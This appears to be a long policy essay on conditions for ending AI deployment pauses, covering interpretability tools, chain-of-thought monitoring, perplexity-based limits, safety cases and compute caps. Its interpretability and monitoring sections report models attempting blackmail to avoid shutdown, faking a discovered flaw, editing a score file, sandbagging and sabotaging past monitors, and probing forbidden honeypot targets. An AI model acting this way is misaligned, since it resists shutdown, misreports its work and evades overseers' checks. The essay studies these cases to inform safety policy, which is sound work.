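It is probably possible to prove that a system meets some requirements, such as "This program never sends data to an address outside the approved list," which concerns only what the computer does. Proving "This model never helps anyone to build a weapon" would also require a mathematical description of the world outside the computer, because the claim depends partly on what people do with the model's answers. If that description is wrong, the conclusion may be false even though every step of the proof is correct.

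This lets a developer prove something true but unhelpful. It could define harmful output as any text containing certain banned phrases, or prove a property of a small model and then sell a larger one that the proof doesn't cover. A bound can also sound stricter than it is. If a proof limits harmful answers to one in a million, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still give 1,000 harmful answers a day.

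To rule out proofs about toy systems, Finke suggests requiring proofs for a class of AI that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. Such a proof, with a suitable definition of harm, would justify broad release with little further testing for the dangers it covered. But Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. A pause that waited for a proof might never end.

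### One model or the next one

Some of these milestones concern a single model, while others concern a method that works on many. A proof applies to one exact set of weights, and further training would void it. A list of features also describes a single model. Planted-flaw tests and Amodei's goal measure how good auditors and their tools are, so a success could also count for later models.

A developer holding back one finished model only needs to understand that model. Its researchers could spend two years on it and use methods that would not work on any other model. But their explanation would lose much of its value when the company retrained the model. If OpenAI had fully explained GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, it would still have had to find out how much of the explanation applied to GPT-6.2.

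How much carries over to a new model depends on what Olah calls universality, the tendency of different networks to develop the same features and circuits. If universality is strong, researchers could build a catalogue of features and circuits and recognise most of them in each new model. If it is weak, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah thinks universality probably holds to some extent, and many features recur across image models. It is less certain that a dangerous feature would recur in a recognisable form.

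Tools that work on one model may not work on another either. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated their experiments on a different base model, the planting methods that made a given quirk easiest to find sometimes changed. They advise researchers to retest a technique on each new base model before relying on it. The next frontier model will also be more capable than the one auditors validated their tools on, and may be better at concealing what it is doing.

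A rule that covers all future models therefore needs a method that has been tested on models its designers have never seen. The auditors would choose their tools and define a clean result in advance. They would then have a few weeks to examine a new model in which someone else had planted new flaws. They would have to pass again after each large increase in ability, because passing on an older model would be weak evidence that the method works on a much stronger one.

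## Whether interpretability can yet carry the decision

Interpretability tools can already expose bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss, and such a finding is a good reason to keep a model on hold. But developers cannot yet use these tools to rule out other bad behaviour, so they could not safely end a pause on that evidence alone.

### Reading what a model has not written down

The most useful recent tool is Anthropic's "Jacobian lens", described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It lists the words that a model's activations incline it to say, whether or not it says them.

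A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates the activations. To build the lens for one layer, the researchers measured how a small change in that layer's activations alters the final layer's activations, both for the current word and for later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 sample texts. This average is J = E[∂h_final/∂h], where h is the chosen layer's activations, h_final is the final layer's activations and E denotes the average. Multiplying h by J estimates what h will contribute to the final layer's activations, and the model's normal output step turns that estimate into a score for every word. The researchers then read the highest-scoring words.

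The list would be much less useful if it only reflected decisions that the model made elsewhere, so the researchers edited the activations to see whether the answers changed. When Claude works out the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude answered 6 instead of 8 after the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". At least some of the model's reasoning therefore uses the concepts on the list.

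The researchers also used the lens on a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model reads that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the list included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 percent of them it described the scenario as a test in its written reasoning.

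Gurnee and colleagues then removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, such as "fake", "simulation" and "benchmark". In another 180 runs, the model called the scenario a test only 3 percent of the time and attempted blackmail 13 times (7 percent). Based on the earlier 180 runs, which had no blackmail, testers could have said with 95 percent confidence that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7 percent. The rate after the edit was more than four times that limit.

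Anthropic had seen something similar before releasing the same model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to zero in Anthropic's tests. The rate rose to about 8 percent when researchers subtracted a single pattern associated with evaluation awareness. Both results concern one model from one company, but the researchers used different methods and reached similar figures.

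Neither figure necessarily shows how the model would behave in a real office. Editing activations can have side effects, and the DeepMind team regards ruling these out as a core difficulty. "Fake" also appeared on the list when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results meant to manipulate it, so removing the concept might impair a model's judgement about real fraud as well as its ability to recognise tests. In most of the edited runs, Sonnet 4.5 still refused to blackmail anyone, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

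Even so, a developer that saw 13 blackmail attempts would have good reason to delay a release until it knew more. If the edited runs had also shown no blackmail attempts, the developer would have learned less, because the edit might not have removed all of the model's awareness.

### Catching lies and hidden goals

Gurnee and colleagues also examined sessions from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a flaw in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that hinted at deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers.

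A careful reader of the full record could have seen what the model did in both sessions. The lens adds evidence that these were not honest mistakes, which matters because a developer would treat a careless model differently from a dishonest one. But a few chosen examples can't show how often the lens detects a lie, or how often it raises a false alarm.

To learn more about that, researchers need models with known faults. Gurnee and colleagues took a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks, and compared versions saved at different stages with one that never had this training. They gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of its answers. The words hardly ever appeared for the clean version but were common for the others, even after safety training had partly corrected the fault.

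However, the words were already common when the model had been trained only on invented documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. The lens may therefore have picked up the content of the model's recent training as much as its disposition to act. This fits the earlier finding that narrow training leaves traces even on unrelated text, and it is another reason to expect natural faults to be harder to find.

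The lens also worked on the model from a well-known blind audit. That model had a hidden aim of pleasing the automated scorers used in training, and it believed, for example, that they liked recipes with chocolate. "Reward" and "bias" appeared on the lens's list even when the question was 17 times 23, and neither appeared for a model without the hidden aim. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the hidden aim. An auditor who did not know it would have had to pick out those two words from others such as "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The investigator in AuditBench also lacked such knowledge and often failed.

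A deeper limitation of the lens is that much of what a model does never involves these concepts. Researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Claude said French when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. According to Anthropic, a model that cannot use these concepts at all still speaks fluently but loses almost all of its ability to reason in several steps.

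A complicated new plan to escape from a test environment would probably need several steps of reasoning, so the lens has a fair chance of exposing it. But a bad habit that training has rewarded thousands of times might become as automatic as Spanish grammar and never appear on the lens's list. The lens may also miss concepts that have no one-word name. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient.

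A developer can also change what the lens shows. The same researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for one. They then tested it, without asking for reflections, on 27 long sessions in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more prominent on the lens's list. When they removed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22.

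This is promising as a training method because the added concepts made the model more honest. But if a developer used the method and then cited those words as evidence that the model was honest, the evidence would partly be a product of the training. An auditor would need separate evidence that the model's behaviour had changed too.

### Simple detectors and the retreat from full explanation

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features, would help detect harmful intent in users' requests, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

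The simplest detector, a linear probe, did best. It takes a weighted sum of all the activations and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. It was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one feature from an autoencoder could not learn even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences that would have made the task too easy. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods gave similar results for finding that kind of problem too.

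These results are good news for safeguards against misuse. A developer has thousands of examples of harmful requests, and a linear probe trained on them takes little compute to run. A probe for deception is much harder to build, because a developer has few confirmed examples of its newest model deceiving people in earnest. A probe trained on planted deception might only detect signs that the deception was planted.

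The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, and by December 2025 it had also given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes that goal as still far out of reach, for several reasons. Autoencoders' reconstruction errors show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate and hide what the first part did. Models now also work through long sessions with many tools, which are far harder to explain than a single answer. The team still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but thinks most would achieve more by working on measurable tasks.

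Neel Nanda, who leads the team, now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. A developer that made a pause wait for a complete list of a model's features would be relying on work that one of the leading teams no longer prioritizes.

### When models write down less

Chain-of-thought monitoring has been the easiest way to examine what lies behind a model's behaviour, since anyone can read the written reasoning. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought. This was reassuring, because such models will find it hard to keep a plan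 out of their written reasoning.

By September, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

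These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide. OpenAI saw no sign of secret codes in Astra's reasoning, and found that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. So there is no evidence here that Astra conceals plans in ordinary use. But the absence of such plans from a model's written reasoning is now weaker evidence that it has none. In 2025, METR relied on GPT-5's written reasoning to judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and the same method would be less convincing for Astra.

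Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

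As a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have a greater need for checks on its internals, but they also lose one of the best ways to find out whether those checks work. If a detector flags a session as sabotage and the model wrote "I will leave this bug in", a reader can confirm the alarm. If the model wrote nothing like that, the alarm may be false or the model may have planned the sabotage without writing it down, and the reader can't easily tell which.

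Gurnee and colleagues depended on written reasoning in the same way. They knew they had suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of the blackmail test largely because it stopped mentioning the test. If a model never mentioned its suspicions, the researchers would have nothing to compare.

Researchers could still test with planted flaws, or edit a model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They can also calibrate a detector on a model that writes its reasoning openly, then use it on one that does not, though they would have to assume the detector works equally well on both. Developers therefore have good reason to do this calibration soon and to keep the models that reason more openly available for it.

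### The argument for waiting

The case for making a deployment pause wait for interpretability rests on three premises:

1. Good behaviour in tests is no longer enough to show that a highly capable model is safe to deploy.
2. Evidence from inside a model can distinguish good conduct from good conduct under observation.
3. A pause gives researchers the time to obtain that evidence.

If these are all true, a developer should hold back the model until it has the evidence, as long as the danger avoided outweighs what is lost by waiting. Amodei expressed the worry behind this argument in 2025. He expected AI systems comparable to a country full of geniuses, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

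### Dangers that understanding does not remove

The results from Sonnet 4.5 are strong evidence that good behaviour in tests is not enough. Amodei says that testing a model for deceit by talking to it is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it.

The best objection is that this matters only when the danger comes from the model's own aims. A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's network doesn't need the model to deceive anybody. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model for any purpose, however well the developer understood the model. Testers can check defences against misuse and theft without explaining how the model works, and many of the pauses in 2026 concerned these defences.

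On misuse, Amodei replies that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error. If researchers could see inside a model, he argues, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. The linear probes that recognised disguised requests are a small step towards this, but researchers cannot yet block every jailbreak. Interpretability has no comparable use against theft.

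An interpretability condition therefore suits a pause prompted by a model's behavior, such as the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. It would be the wrong condition for a pause caused by weak security, and a developer with both problems would have to solve both.

### Nanda's doubts about reliability

Nanda himself has made the best case against relying on evidence from inside a model. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he writes that he used to see interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that a model can fake its outward behaviour, but he thinks people assume, without good reason, that reading its internals has no equally serious problems.

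Nanda points out that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and that it is very hard to prove a model is not deceptive. Even if researchers could explain 99 percent of a model, the deception might be in the part they missed.

One reader of his post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could get round this by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they try to explain. A further worry was that a model rebuilt this way might still carry information that nobody understood. The idea is far from practical for a frontier model.

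A better reply is to accept Nanda's point and ask for less. He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose that behavioural tests catch 75 percent of dangerous flaws and an internal check catches half of the rest, bringing the total to 87.5 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, the internal check would have to catch 99.6 percent of the flaws that the tests missed, and no current tool comes near that rate.

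So interpretability can make a release much safer without making it safe enough against the worst dangers. Nanda reaches a similar conclusion and wants developers to use interpretability alongside other methods, since it may catch different problems. In a passage quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he adds that he doesn't expect any other method to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive either. A pause that waited for a guarantee would therefore have no foreseeable end, whichever method the developer chose.

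His doubts also apply mainly to AI far more capable than people. He expects powerful systems below that level to be much easier to evaluate, and most deployment pauses in the near future will concern these systems.

Another reader suggested that experiments with planted flaws may understate the value of internal evidence. Developers train their commercial models intensively to sound friendly and harmless, so what such a model says about itself may reveal little. Researchers rarely train their test models this way to the same degree, so flaws in those models may be easier to find through conversation. Internal evidence could therefore be more useful in a real audit than in an experiment where simple questions work well.

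Internal evidence also has to persuade people, and a reader who studies ways to control untrusted AI doubted that it would convince others that a model was deceptive. A developer's safety team could have trouble using a list of suspicious words to keep a profitable model on hold. The blackmail experiment suggests a solution, because the researchers used what they found inside the model to bring out behaviour that anyone could read. An executive might dismiss the word "leverage" in a list, but would find 13 blackmail attempts harder to ignore.

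### How long the wait might last

A pause may not give researchers enough time, because nobody knows how much they need. Amodei bet that a reliable "brain scan" would arrive between 2030 and 2035. If a developer held back a model finished in 2026 until then, rivals would overtake the developer and the model would be obsolete before anyone could use it. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that policymakers may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing down at the risk of falling behind. A developer facing that choice would probably abandon the condition long before it was met.

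The reply is that a developer doesn't have to wait for the complete scan. Amodei writes that every advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose. Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness in an ordinary audit before release. A pause that waited for a check like this would probably last weeks or months, because the method already exists.

The field's record gives more reason to pause briefly for partial tools than to pause for a long time until complete ones exist. Until about 2020, researchers mostly studied image models, where they found neurons that detected things like wheels and cars. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers could now trace a language model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which was possible a year earlier. Later that year, the DeepMind team looked back with disappointment on progress towards full explanations.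 Both can be right, since researchers can find millions of concepts and still be far from explaining the whole model.

Another objection is that researchers need new models to study. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, work on suppressing evaluation awareness needed a model that showed it severely, and Sonnet 4.5 was one of the best available. The DeepMind team thinks researchers should wait for more capable models before studying some questions. A long pause in training could therefore prevent researchers from studying the behaviour they most need to understand.

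### Studying a model that already exists

This last objection is much weaker against a deployment pause, because researchers already have the model they need to understand. They can run it as often as they like, edit its activations and test their explanations directly. They can also compare versions saved during training to find out when a suspicious pattern first appeared.

A developer that has paused deployment can also give interpretability researchers some of the computing power that customers would otherwise use. The researchers have to run the model to study it, so the pause must allow some internal use. They should work where the model cannot reach the internet or influence the training of its successor, because they do not yet trust it.

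Withholding a model also keeps most researchers from studying it. Amodei thinks interpretability is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community works on it. Anthropic has published code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes how an outside author reproduced a small example on an openly available model. Outsiders can test the method on openly available models, but they can't use it on an unreleased Anthropic model unless the company gives them access.

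A developer could already adopt a modest interpretability condition with the tools available in 2026. Before a pause began, it would choose a set of alignment tests and a highest acceptable rate of serious misbehaviour, such as 1 percent. Its researchers would run the tests with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed, then repeat them with unrelated patterns removed to check whether editing the activations was enough by itself to cause bad behaviour. They would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent in those tests. The pause would continue if the model failed, and even if it passed, the developer would still need to show that its safeguards and security were adequate.

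## Limits that hold until a safety milestone is met

Several proposals from late 2026 combine a capability threshold with a safety milestone. Developers would stop at an agreed level of capability and go further only after their safety work reached an agreed level.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made one such proposal on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to commit to common limits, and to cross the first one only after they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which has become less reliable. Developers would then agree on further limits, mainly on training. Pachocki also wants them to agree on how to test such models and look for holes in their safety cases by the time the models are first used, whether in internal deployment or public release.

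Pachocki is in a hurry because he expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety research. For over a year, OpenAI had given its models unsolved problems in mathematics. When it upgraded to a stronger model, that model began answering long-standing questions one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027.

### What log-perplexity measures

The limits would rest partly on log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score a model, researchers run it on text that it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

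L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to token tᵢ after reading all the earlier ones. L is the log-perplexity, and e^L is the perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is about 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

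OpenAI measured the scores below on its own internal code. The third column is e^−L, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
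| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | About 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that solved open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Small differences add up over a long text. On a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about 10 billion (e^23) times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. The window that worries Pachocki is 0.06 to 0.08 away from 0.76, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

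This measure has advantages as the basis for a limit. Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative after models have outgrown today's benchmarks. A developer can also track it during a training run and stop before anyone has used the model. It also takes account of better methods, which a cap on training compute does not, as a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus points out in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

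### The weaknesses of a perplexity limit

Pachocki admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He also writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and that he does not know what will appear at 0.70. Mowshowitz adds that the leap in mathematics came when everything about the models was improving, so the lower score may not have caused it. A limit at 0.70 is still reasonable because it would restrict how far developers go before they can monitor the new abilities that appear, even though the score does not mark a known danger.

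A bigger problem, which Pachocki also concedes, is that perplexity misses advances made outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The graph may understate the difference, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models and may not have corrected for that. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stay close to GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the progress of the next two and a half years.

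Models that score too high for the limit to cover can still be dangerous. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described this as close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Sol often went after forbidden targets in OpenAI's honeypots, but a limit at 0.8 would not have covered it.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so even an ideal model would score above zero, and Pachocki expects small gains near that floor to bring larger increases in intelligence. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.70 halves its avoidable error, from 0.20 to 0.10, and needs to improve by only 0.05 to halve it again. If developers spaced their limits evenly, each step would then be riskier than the one before.

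Comparing companies is harder still. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token then contains less text and is easier to predict, which lowers the score per token. Suppose company A's model scores 0.80 per token with tokens that average 4.0 bytes, and company B's model scores 0.70 on the same text with tokens that average 3.2 bytes. A's model is the better predictor because its score per byte is lower (0.80/4.0 = 0.20, compared with 0.70/3.2, or about 0.22, for B's). But a limit of 0.75 per token would stop B and let A continue.

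Several OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Suleyman also suggests reporting bits per byte, which is the score per byte divided by ln 2. Manheim's complaint is partly about good faith. He thinks a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

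Even after the adjustment, the choice of test text matters. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on OpenAI's code and perhaps worse on biology papers. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set. Developers would need several shared sets of text, kept out of everyone's training data. Anthropic has not published any scores so far. Mowshowitz thinks securities rules may prevent it from doing so until 14 December because it recently sold shares to the public.

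A limit also gives developers an unusual reason to want a bad score. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. For example, it could make the model move 10 percent of its probability from sensible tokens to nonsense ones. The correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, and the log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model at 0.69 would score almost 0.80, and the company could ignore the nonsense tokens when using it. An auditor who could run the model would catch this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy but thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

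*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, one model might pick the right one of two answers nine times in ten and always give its choice a probability of 99.9 percent. Its confident mistakes would raise its average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity) to 0.69. A second model that is right only eight times in ten, but gives its choices a probability of 80 percent, would have a log loss of 0.50. A limit based on perplexity alone would treat the less accurate model as the more advanced.

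These problems are good reasons to use perplexity alongside tests for specific dangers, as Pachocki intends. Developers could then apply the limit to any model that crosses either threshold, so a company could not avoid the limit by improving its models after pretraining.

### The missing milestone

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the milestone, how to measure it and who would verify it are also unspecified. Developers could settle the limit in a few meetings, because any number a little below today's best score would work, but the milestone is much harder to settle.

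"A successor to CoT monitors" could mean anything from a prototype that works on one model to a system that catches nearly all sabotage. A testable version might require a monitor that does not use the model's written reasoning, catches 95 percent of the sabotage that outsiders plant, and raises false alarms in at most 1 percent of honest sessions. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still get up to 10,000 false alarms daily. Planted sabotage may also be easier to detect than real sabotage.

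Another problem is that developers would have to test the monitor on models within the limit, but they need it for models beyond the limit. Pachocki himself expects today's ways of auditing alignment to work even less well, and models to show more evaluation awareness, as scores fall towards 0.70. So a monitor that passes at 0.76 may fail at 0.69. Successive limits help if they are close together. Developers could go a short way past the first limit, keep the new model isolated, and repeat the test on it before letting employees use it or training a stronger one.

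### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as their own capabilities grow.

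Better monitoring would not be enough to lift a limit of this kind. If researchers could reliably show that a model had no bad intentions, they might meet the milestone in Pachocki's proposal. Altman and Brockman would still ask whether people could follow what the model was doing well enough to overrule it. A person who approves plans they cannot understand has little control over them, even if the planner is honest.

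Altman and Brockman do not say how to compare a model with people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. But an IQ score compares one person with others, and a log-perplexity of 0.70 has no obvious human equivalent. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea and leaves it to society to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models, so the two OpenAI proposals are much the same in the near term.

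Amodei's own plan, published the same day, would also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* identifies the source of authority as the main difference between the two plans. OpenAI wants an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law and does not think self-regulation is enough. He welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

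An agreement among companies could start sooner than a law, but a law would deal better with a developer that refuses to join or leaves when it falls behind. Either way, somebody has to decide which safety improvements correspond to which capabilities, and neither plan contains such a list.

### Safety cases as a way out

One alternative to writing the list in advance is to let each developer present a safety case for a particular model and use. The pause would end if critics failed to find a serious flaw in the case. OpenAI moved in this direction in September, when it said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

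Altman and Brockman want standards that allow for different technical approaches, and a safety case does that better than a fixed test. A company with excellent monitors and a company that keeps its models isolated could both pass. A safety case can also cover several dangers at once.

But a convincing argument can still be wrong. Suppose an argument depends on five claims, and experts are 95 percent sure of each. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. Few people would accept a 23 percent chance that the argument for releasing a dangerous model depends on a false claim.

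Developers can strengthen a safety case by adding safeguards that back one another up. If a filter, a monitor and an automatic shutdown each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together only once in 1,000 times. But if all three rely on the same logs, and the model corrupts those logs in one attempt out of 50, the combined failure rate is about 2 percent, some 20 times higher. Critics of a safety case should therefore spend much of their time looking for things that several safeguards share.

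How much effort critics put in also matters a great deal. Finke describes work by Zou and colleagues (2025), who paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. The testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and many succeeded in some of the cases, but nobody succeeded in all ten. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded in all ten. A developer that stopped after the first round would have had a safety case that was badly misleading, even though it was honest and well documented.

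Stein-Perlman raises a more basic objection. He argues that even if it were safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and he doubts that anyone will find out soon. If he is right, reviewers would have to either reject every safety case or accept cases that prove little. He seems right about models that might conceal their aims, because current tools are poor at ruling out hidden flaws. But he is too pessimistic about misuse and theft, where testers can attack the safeguards directly, and about limited internal use, where the safety case has to establish much less.

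### Caps on research computing

The AI Futures Project sums up its position in the title of a post, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Stein-Perlman also ranks these caps first, followed by waiting periods for new models.

The main argument for a research cap is that it slows the whole process that produces better models. If a government only forbids models above a certain capability, researchers can keep improving their methods on models just below that limit, and unused methods accumulate. Stein-Perlman worries that a rival country will steal them, and that the country that had held back would then probably give up its limits at once. A research cap reduces the computing power available for experiments, so researchers discover fewer methods.

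Enforcing a cap also requires no judgement about safety, because inspectors would only have to count chips and check what runs on them. It takes effect even if no one can identify the dangerous models, which is a great advantage while testing is unreliable.

But the cap has to distinguish research from other uses. A company that serves millions of customers has many chips running finished models, and it could try to learn from that traffic or describe experiments as customer service. Safety researchers also need computing power. Including them in the cap slows their work, but if they are exempt, some companies will call their capability work safety research.

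A more important limitation for a deployment pause is that a research cap doesn't determine whether a finished model should be deployed. A company that complies with the cap for two years might still produce a model that helps amateurs build weapons, and would then have to decide whether to release it. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block a release or an internal deployment. He sees huge problems with governments making these decisions, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A government could therefore use a cap to control the speed of research and require a safety case for each new model to decide whether it can be deployed.

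A cap still needs an end condition. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. That condition is itself a safety milestone, and one of the hardest to define. He would pause research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. American research might therefore restart without any progress on safety.

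### When a treaty could loosen its limits

Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would limit the computing power used to train AI, and Finke quotes three of their conditions for lifting the limits. One is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The other two are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored AI project "that proceeds with due caution".

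These conditions cover the right dangers, but each contains a word that the parties could argue about for years. Scientists rarely reach complete consensus, and they would disagree about who counts as an expert. "Strong" and "due" have no agreed measure. A country could cite a dissenting scientist to keep the limits or a satisfied panel to lift them.

Finke imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China under which the compute limit rises in stages. He rates seven kinds of condition on accuracy, verifiability, respect for national sovereignty and precedent in earlier treaties.

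| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
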